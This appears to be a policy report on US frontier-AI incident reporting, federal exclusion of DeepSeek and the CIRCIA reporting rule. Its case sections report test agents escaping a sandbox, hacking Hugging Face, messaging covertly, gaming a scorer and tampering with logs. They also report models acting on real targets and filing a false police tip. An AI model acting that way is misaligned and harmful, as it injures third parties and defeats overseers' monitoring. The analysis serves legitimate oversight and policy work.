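# Cyber incident reporting by frontier AI developers and limits on government use of foreign AI

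## The two policies and the terms they use

The United States has begun to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a matter of cybersecurity, largely through two policies. The first, incident reporting, requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a government office about serious incidents, such as when someone steals a copy of a model or a model escapes its test environment. The second, exclusion, bars federal agencies from buying or running AI from suppliers in rival states, which in practice has meant China and, so far, only the company DeepSeek.

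Incident reporting rules require domestic developers to give the government information, but they don't require anyone to stop selling or using a product. Exclusion rules apply to the government and its contractors, and bar certain products from government use. Under the Department of Homeland Security's order against it, DeepSeek doesn't have to file reports or pay fines, but it loses a government customer. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the order covers only civilian agencies' systems and purchases, so private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek's models.

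Exclusion also creates a reporting duty somewhat like incident reporting. A federal contractor must check whether it has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on a contract, and must report any it finds within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). But these reports only list products, and they are required even if nothing has gone wrong.

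An incident reporting rule needs a reporting trigger, meaning the event or finding that creates the duty to report, and a reporting clock, meaning the time allowed and the moment from which it runs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets a clock of seven days from discovery. *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, a press release in the Gladewater Mirror, lists as triggers both events, such as theft of a model and attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore have to report to the government because of a test result, even if no incident had occurred.

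Such a duty applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious examples, but lawmakers have not agreed on how to identify frontier developers. The laws of California, New York and Illinois use the computing power that goes into a model, according to a legal digest from Mondaq (2026). A House bill on emergency shutdown would combine thresholds of $100 million in computing power and $500 million in annual revenue, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported. A Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers uses research spending, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Moran would let the Commerce Department designate the models. The White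 House has a voluntary framework, and one person involved told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it more or less relies on companies to know when they are making a frontier model.

### Weights, and where a model runs

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. A copied weights file is therefore a much worse loss than, for example, a leaked customer list, and Moran's bill and the Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers both name weights in their provisions on theft.

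An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, modify and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives much the same definition. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and so are many from Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Moonshot AI (the Kimi family). Publishing weights is hard to undo, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, has openly built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. An agency could therefore end up with Chinese weights inside software from an American vendor, which complicates any rule based on the supplier's name.

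How an agency runs a model matters as much as where the model comes from. Suppose an analyst at the Department of Agriculture wants DeepSeek to summarise a contractor's unpublished report. The analyst could paste it into DeepSeek's app, which is called hosted use. The app sends the text to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the model runs, and returns the summary. DeepSeek then has the report and any details the analyst entered to open an account.

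Alternatively, the department's engineers could download DeepSeek's weights, load them onto a machine in the department's data centre or one rented from an American cloud company, and give the analyst a chat window connected to it. This is called self-hosted use. The model is the same, and the summary may well be too, but the report stays on servers that the department or its cloud provider controls.

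Some federal employees have tried to use DeepSeek's hosted service. The Department of Agriculture blocked one attempt to reach it in the first half of 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The Pentagon cut off access in January 2025 after it emerged that some employees had used it.

Much of the argument over exclusion depends on which of these uses people mean. Homeland Security's stated reasons for its order, as reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, largely concern hosted use: DeepSeek collects user data and stores it in China, and prompts and answers pass through servers there. Proper self-hosting removes those concerns, but it doesn't fix problems that training has left in the weights. A model might still be biased, write insecure code, or contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that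 appears only when a particular input is present.

### Cyber incidents, safety incidents and things that nearly happened

A cyber incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. For Hugging Face, this was a familiar kind of cyber incident, an intrusion by an outsider.

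For OpenAI, the same episode was a safety incident, meaning an event in which a model causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes its developer's control, whether or not anyone broke into a system. Nobody had broken into OpenAI, so a rule that covers only the victims of intrusions would require a report from Hugging Face but not from OpenAI, although OpenAI is the company that could explain how the model got out. Axios reported in September that existing state laws do not cover what happened in this case.

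A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. For example, Homeland Security cited critical vulnerabilities that researchers had found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), but this doesn't mean that anyone had exploited them. Governments tend to handle vulnerabilities separately from incidents, since the aim is to fix a flaw before many people hear of it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI calls for a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate the patches, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

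A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The visa forms may qualify. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. The department processed none of them and its systems remained secure, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Perhaps these forms could not have caused serious harm, but it is worrying to learn late that a model has filed unauthorised applications with a government. Near misses are an awkward legal category because somebody has to judge what might have happened.

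Distillation fits none of these terms neatly. It means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely and legitimately do it with their own models. The dispute is over large-scale distillation that violates the provider's terms, often through fraudulent accounts. The customer asks a very large number of questions and keeps the answers, without copying the weights or needing to break into a server. In September 2026 three federal agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American frontier models on an industrial scale, and named six companies, including DeepSeek. A statute that defines an incident as unauthorised access to weights would probably not cover this.

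### The federal bodies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. It also oversees the removal of DeepSeek from agency systems. The Commerce Department, which handles export controls and technical standards, would receive the reports under Moran's bill.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce, tests AI models, but its standing is uncertain. In May 2026, Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI was then told to take its announcement down, and the June executive order left the centre out, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

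By contrast, the same order made the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, one of the agencies that determine which models count as frontier models.

The Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), an interagency body set up under a 2018 law, looks for supply chain risks in what the government buys. It can recommend an exclusion and removal order, which bars agencies from buying a supplier's products and requires them to remove any already in use. A cabinet-level official then decides whether to issue the order.

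### Why lawmakers pair them, and why they come apart

The House report of November 2026 contains both policies. Among its 12 recommendations, which Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises, are a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and a role for CISA in coordinating reports of AI-related cyber incidents. The New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer did something similar on September 18, announcing one bill to make American developers submit models to the NSA before release and another to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. (Pre-release review is not incident reporting, but it too brings the government information that only developers have.)

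The habit predates both examples. In June 2025, the two leaders of the House's China committee joined Rep. Josh Gottheimer on a bill that would direct the NSA to write a playbook for protecting American AI (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). About two weeks later, the same two leaders backed a bill to bar agencies from using AI controlled by foreign adversaries (The Washington Times, 2025).

Part of the explanation is that CISA has a role in both policies, and the House Homeland Security Committee follows CISA closely. The opening remarks at a June 2026 hearing on AI security covered briefings with the leading American laboratories, the investigation of Chinese models, and CISA's new duties within a few sentences, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

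The two policies are also based on the same view of the threat. If models can find and exploit software flaws by themselves, the same people could get that capability by stealing a model from an American laboratory or by downloading a free Chinese one. The House Homeland Security Committee emphasizes a September finding by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu built working exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Distillation also connects the policies, since Chinese companies use what they extract from American models in competing products, and reports from American developers would be some of the best evidence of this. Politics is probably another link, since a member of Congress who wants to put obligations on American companies has an easier time if the same package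 shuts out their Chinese rivals.

The two policies do not depend on each other. The case for reporting is that the government knows too little about what happens inside frontier developers and could do something useful if it knew more. Whether this is true does not depend on China having an AI industry. The case for exclusion is that certain foreign products carry risks that agencies cannot check or cannot accept, which would still apply if US developers such as OpenAI were completely open with the government.

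People do separate the two policies. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a commentary for the legal site Lawfare, calls the House report "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks of Chinese open-weight models, because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect, whoever made it. Uren sees a bigger danger in American companies coming to depend on cheap Chinese models because they lack a good domestic alternative. A reader could agree with all of this and still want American developers to report their incidents.

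The Trump administration made the opposite choice between the two policies in the summer of 2026. It had considered mandatory reviews of frontier models, but the June order made them voluntary, and Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. On July 24 his homeland security secretary signed the DeepSeek order. These decisions are consistent. Excluding a foreign supplier places no burden on American developers and may win them business, while a reporting duty takes up their time and causes them some embarrassment. The government, as a customer, can also decline to buy a product under existing procurement law, whereas a general duty on private companies to report would need a new federal statute.

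### The position in December 2026

Exclusion is already in force, but its scope is narrow. Homeland Security, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence have each issued orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), so the policy extends beyond civilian agencies. The Homeland Security order names no other Chinese developer, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The wider bans on Chinese models in Gottheimer's bill and the House report are still proposals.

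California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Congress has passed no comparable law. A White House working group, the Super Intelligence Force, has declared that reporting security incidents is a national security duty and not voluntary, but published accounts of its statement mention no penalty or means of checking compliance. Moran's bill, the Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers and the FRONTIER Act have not become law. The FRONTIER Act is a broader House measure that one of its sponsors is rewriting to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in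 early January 2027 unless it acts first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

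## Security incidents at AI developers

The debate over reporting covers five kinds of security incident. A developer's own model may attack outside systems. Intruders may break into the ordinary computer systems of a developer or its supplier, and some may steal or alter model weights. Customers may use a model to attack other people, and competitors may open false accounts to train their own models on its answers. A duty to report does little good if it falls on someone who doesn't know about the incident, so it matters who finds out first. It also matters who gets hurt and what a government office could do with early notice.

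Developers have published most about attacks by their own models, nearly all of it since July 2026.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which models try to find and exploit software flaws inside a sealed environment. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The models escaped the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to customers in a version with more safeguards, and an internal research model that did most of the work.

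OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents (models that act through software tools) began leaving each other messages on an internal server that distributes software packages. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using these messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

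On July 5, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6, and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating. Agents reached the internet again on July 8.

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. It took the two companies another week to work out together what had happened:

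- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, going by a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.)
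- July 19: Another alert led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- July 20: OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its intruder had taken them. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.
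- July 21: OpenAI (2026) announced publicly that its models were responsible.
- July 27: Hugging Face published a technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.
- July 28: OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It also corrected an impression left by its first notice, which had mentioned a "pre-release" model. This was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
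- August 26: OpenAI's technical report supplied the history from May onwards, and outside investigators published their own findings the same day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had used the message board between July 7 and July 13, according to a summary by Greenblatt. They developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. OpenAI's first notice had described models fixated on solving a test. The attempt to tamper with logs is more worrying for anyone designing a reporting rule, because developers need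 logs to detect incidents.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had the earliest signs of trouble, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack.

If OpenAI had filed a report with the government on July 6, it probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, but it might have shortened the search for the culprit. The report would have described a compromised internal server and a flaw that the vendor was about to fix. OpenAI's own responders had the same facts, and the hacking tests still restarted on July 7. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about autonomous agents run by unknown persons, and an office that already held OpenAI's report could have asked whether the agents were OpenAI's. Instead, the companies made the connection while sorting out stolen credentials.

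The delay could have had more serious consequences, because until July 20 Hugging Face had good reason to suspect a criminal or a foreign state. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

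### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected.

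In one incident, Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It had concluded that the target was real but carried on. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to go further. In a third incident, a newer model than Opus 4.7 compromised one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

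Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two it was able to reach had not noticed anything. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

These cases are a problem for any system that relies on victims to report. Hugging Face had a security team that could catch an unusual attack over a weekend, but most organisations that a stray model might reach probably don't. In such incidents, often only the developer has a record of what happened, and it may not read that record for months.

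These incidents also provide the best evidence that circulating reports can help. Anthropic had overlooked an April incident for about three months, but found it within two days of starting to look, which it did because OpenAI had published a report. A government office that received an early report could ask every other developer to run the same search and warn the owners of affected systems. But OpenAI published without waiting for a federal statute, so this is stronger evidence that disclosure is useful than that the law should require it.

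### The false police tip

Anthropic published another batch of incidents on October 9, which it considered much less severe. Its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted web forms, got around fees or access requirements, and used link-shortening services to evade other limits, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*. In two cases, a model obtained public data without paying the usual fee.

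A false tip to police caused the most trouble. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

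Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and told the public on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill, would have shortened only the nine days, and only if the law covered an event this small.

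The police would not have found the fake murder tip on their own, because their records had it marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They found no sign of a breach of their systems, so there was no cyber incident in the ordinary sense. The criminal law doesn't fit the case well. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the statute applies to "a person".

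The White House's Super Intelligence Force learned of this batch on October 9, two days after the police did, according to its statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Officials said the same day that AI companies must notify affected parties. An early report about one spam tip would have given them little to act on. But officials could learn from reports of many such submissions that agents were filling in forms across several government agencies, which no single agency can see from its own inbox. They could then ask a developer to stop the process responsible.

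The number of such incidents is growing. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and it apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but in some of them the agents only faked results.

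### Breaches of ordinary systems and suppliers

Hugging Face is also a supplier to other developers, which is why OpenAI first contacted it about OpenAI's own data. For Hugging Face's other customers, the July incident was a fairly ordinary supplier breach, although the culprit was unusual.

In its first notice, the company reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI later reported that more had been taken, including credentials for production databases and dozens of keys to other companies' services. A breach like this can spread well beyond the supplier, because each stolen key may give access to an account elsewhere. One agent also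 copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.

On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

The supplier's or developer's security staff will usually notice such a breach first, as they would at a bank or a hospital, and the supplier's customers will often hear about it last. With an early report, the government can warn other customers and tell other organisations about a flaw in software that they also run. OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to the vendor, JFrog, on July 6, but within days the agents had found a different flaw in the same product. Other companies running that software had reason to want to know about both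 flaws quickly.

The government could also help a victim get tools. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender handling malicious code from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and ran it on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in house. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. A government office that learned of an attack early could vouch for the victim on the first day to help it get this kind of access.

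### Theft of weights

No developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The nearest public case concerns other secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case shows how an insider could get around defences against outside attackers.

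During the summer, agents working on a test repeatedly took over parts of OpenAI's research systems without much attempt at stealth, and the company needed weeks to understand what was happening. A human intruder with similar agents would presumably be quieter. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like these. After the incident, it put the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been keeping elsewhere. This suggests that storage had been less restricted before, but it doesn't show that the agents, or anyone else, could have taken the weights of a commercial model.

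Tampering is harder to document. In July an agent replaced a trusted component in one of OpenAI's internal stores with its own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the replacement. The component was part of a hacking test, not a model, but an intruder with similar access to a training system might be able to plant a backdoor.

The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a developer that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. However, Chinese companies have reportedly gone to great trouble to buy millions of answers from American models. This is some evidence against theft, since it would make less sense if they already had the weights.

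If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would lose its most valuable asset, but other people might suffer more, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. The developer's security team would probably notice first, if anyone did. If it missed the theft, an intelligence agency might see signs of the model abroad. A developer can't cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password, so the best chance of containing the theft is to learn of it early enough to interrupt the copying. If it's too late for that, an early report still lets the government warn other developers about the same intruder and tell network defenders what the stolen model can do.

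### Customers who use a model to attack others

Attackers can misuse a developer's model through an ordinary account, without stealing it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code programming agent to scout and break into systems at about 30 targets. The group had access as a customer, and nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems.

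*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an unsigned online case file that also covers the Anthropic report, describes a campaign with no known link to a state. One operator reportedly used two companies' AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering some of the attacker's materials. An anonymous compilation is weak evidence for these details, but if they are correct, one person did work that used to require a team.

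The targets suffer the harm, but when the developer hosts the model, it has a good chance of noticing first because the attacker's instructions go through an account the developer can inspect. The Mexican case suggests that this can't be relied on, since an outside security company made the disclosure. When an attacker self-hosts an open-weight model, the developer cannot see how it is used.

Early reports are probably most useful when an attacker is using a developer's model. The developer may have a list of targets while the attack is still under way, and the government can warn them, including foreign governments that might not respond to an AI company. The government can also compare reports from different developers. If an attacker divides the work between two developers' models, each developer may see only fairly innocent requests, and only someone with both sets can see the attack.

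### Distillation through false accounts

Distillers also work through customer accounts. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

In February 2026, American developers made detailed accusations against other companies. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House's China committee. According to Fox News, Google described campaigns that had used more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, and attributed them to private companies.

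On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, using billions of tokens (word fragments that models process) across millions of exchanges. They called this the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

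The agencies' evidence, reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, is fairly specific. They alleged that DeepSeek had drawn on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models. They also said the companies hid the traffic by using fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying information, and systems that switched routes when a developer blocked one. Much of this evidence presumably comes from the developers' own records, which outsiders can't check.

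They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" without saying that Beijing directed them.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance but did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. China's commerce ministry had denied an earlier accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation is common in both countries, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* shows. The second point has some force, since the American agencies accept that distillation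 is a legitimate technique.

The American developers lose most directly, because a competitor gets some of the benefit of their spending at a fraction of the cost. In April the White House also argued that distillation can remove guardrails. The developer is again well placed to notice distillation first, from odd patterns across many accounts, but a reseller or cloud company may notice it sooner, as Microsoft apparently did.

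If several developers reported incidents early, the government could connect accounts that look unrelated when each developer sees only its own, and could gather evidence for the sanctions it has threatened. The agencies called for more information sharing. They also suggested that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would worsen service for any ordinary customer suspected by mistake.

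Earlier reports might not change much. The White House committed in April to countering distillation, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect the plan to frighten China's AI companies. The government also already had reports. OpenAI wrote to Congress in February, almost seven months before the three agencies published their advisory.

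## How existing cyber incident reporting works

In most of the incidents of 2026, AI developers decided whom to tell and when. For ordinary cyberattacks, governments have been replacing that discretion with legal duties. The broadest American example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022 and would require a large part of the economy to report attacks to CISA. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), leaves many details to a regulation that CISA drafted in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The reporting duties won't apply until CISA issues a final regulation and it takes effect.

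Two attacks did much to get the law passed. In one, intruders hid malicious code in legitimate updates to SolarWinds' Orion software. In the other, attackers compromised Kaseya, which helps run other organisations' computer systems. Both attacks spread from a supplier to its customers, and many of them could see only a small part of the damage. CISA wants early reports so that it can recognise campaigns like these and warn organisations that the attackers haven't reached yet.

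### Who would have to report

CIRCIA applies to organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations in those sectors must report. Under the draft, an organisation would have to report if it met either of two tests:

- **Size.** It is larger than the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry.
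- **Sector.** It belongs to a listed category, whatever its size. The categories include hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and local governments with populations of 50,000 or more.

An organisation can be "in" a sector without owning anything most people would call critical infrastructure. CISA notes that the government's plan for the food and agriculture sector includes more than 935,000 restaurants and institutional food services. A large restaurant chain, though not a single small restaurant, would therefore have to report a serious attack.

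CISA estimated that the draft rule would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq (2026). It also estimated that the rule would cost the public and private sectors over $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024).

### What counts as a substantial incident

An organisation would have to report a "substantial" cyber incident, which under the draft means one that leads to any of these outcomes:

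- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its information systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider or a software vendor

Unauthorised access through a supplier counts as a reportable incident even if it does little damage, because an attack on a supplier can look minor to each customer and still be a national problem, as with SolarWinds. If a tampered software update lets an intruder into a company's business systems, the company would probably have to report it, even with no evidence of data theft.

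For the other outcomes, the attacker's method doesn't matter. CISA declined some commenters' request to limit reports to attacks on critical systems, partly because each organisation would then have to decide in advance which of its systems were critical. It also chose not to limit reports to novel or sophisticated attacks, since a known technique that works again also warrants a warning.

The draft's examples of incidents that would probably not have to be reported include a brief outage of an unimportant public website, malware that antivirus software quarantines before it runs, and a stolen password that is useless because the system also requires a second proof of identity.

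The duty to report also excludes near misses. The statute's definition of a cyber incident leaves out events that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardize a system or its information. CISA reads this as requiring actual harm, so a failed break-in would not need to be reported. It acknowledges that some other reporting rules cover potential harm or the discovery of a vulnerability, and that there are good policy arguments for either approach.

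The draft also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner. The standard case is a penetration test, in which an organisation hires people to try to break into its own systems. If a cloud provider authorises a test on its own software and the test accidentally cuts off its customers, neither the provider nor the customers would have to report it. The exclusion applies only if the owner of the system where the test caused the incident gave permission beforehand.

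In general, the duty falls on the organisation that suffers the harm. If intruders get into a hospital through its cloud provider, the hospital has to report. The provider has to report only if CIRCIA covers it too and it has suffered a substantial incident of its own. (CISA allows that harm to many customers could add up to a serious disruption of the provider's business, which would count.)

### The clocks and the report

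An organisation has 72 hours to report, starting when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. Congress barred CISA from setting a shorter deadline. The 72 hours start even if the organisation doesn't yet know the cause, as long as the harm is serious enough and somebody may have caused it without lawful authority.

Ransom payments have a separate reporting deadline of 24 hours after payment, even if the attack was too small to count as a substantial incident.

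Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, the staff of a 200-bed hospital conclude that ransomware has locked its patient records. The hospital must report the attack by 9 a.m. on Friday. If it pays the ransom at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, it must report the payment by 3 p.m. on Thursday, or it can file a joint report on the attack and the payment by 9 a.m. on Friday, which gives it another 18 hours to report the payment. If it reports the attack on Friday and pays the following Monday, it must file a supplement within 24 hours of the payment.

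The report itself asks for a lot:

- which systems the attack affected, what they do and where they are
- when the incident began and when the organisation detected it
- the effect on operations, and the kinds of information that intruders may have reached
- the vulnerabilities and techniques that the attacker used, with a sample of any malware the organisation has
- the defences that were in place, and the response so far
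- anything that might identify the attacker

An organisation's first report only has to include the applicable information it has at the time, which makes the 72-hour deadline more manageable. It must then "promptly" send a supplement whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. In OpenAI's case, the account of the Hugging Face incident changed several times over about five weeks, so a duty to update may matter as much as the first deadline.

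Companies have objected to both the speed and the detail required. At public meetings in June 2026, some participants warned that CISA would hold descriptions of many organisations' system designs and unfixed vulnerabilities in one place (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The concern is serious because an intruder who reached those files would have a guide to attacking the organisations that filed them. Fein and colleagues think CISA will still emphasise speed but may ask for less detail.

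When CISA receives a report, the U.S. Code requires it to check immediately whether the incident is part of a continuing threat and, if so, to send anonymised warnings to others who might be at risk. CISA must make the information available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. It must also publish anonymised findings every quarter and brief congressional leaders every month.

### Records, subpoenas and legal protection

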